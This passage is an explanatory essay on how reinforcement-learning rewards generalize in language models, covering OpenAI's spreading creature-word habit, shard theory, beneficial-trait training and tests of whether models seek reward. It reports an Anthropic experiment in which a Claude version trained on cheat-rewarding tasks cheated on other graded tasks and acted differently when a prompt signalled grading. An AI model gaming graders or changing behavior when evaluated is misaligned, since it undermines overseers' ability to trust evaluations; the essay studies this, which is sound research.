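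The goblins are harder to explain as maximization of a weighted sum. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy personality, so it gave the model no reason to use creature words elsewhere. Yet during training, those words increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Shard theory allows for this if the network does not separate the contexts as its designers do, but that flexibility also makes the theory hard to refute. OpenAI says later training on the model's own outputs may have helped the habit spread.

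Other results differ on how far trained behavior spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it still refused ordinary users' harmful requests unless a prompt indicated that it would be graded. This fits the idea of context-bound values. In contrast, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that mixing a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness into the usual rewards improved scores on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on tests unrelated to health. A reward's share of the training data therefore does not reliably predict how widely its effects will spread.

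Researchers have also tested whether models come to pursue the reward itself. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that its grader likes it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that the user likes the style too. To separate these motives, OpenAI describes teaching a model conflicting facts about what the grader wants and what the user or developer wants, then observing whom it obeys. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) reports trying and failing to reproduce reward seeking in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This result from one model is consistent with Turner's claim that agents need not want reward, but it does not show what other models learn.

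Much of this debate has relied on qualitative arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements of GPT-4o could have separated the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of memory and fresher data.
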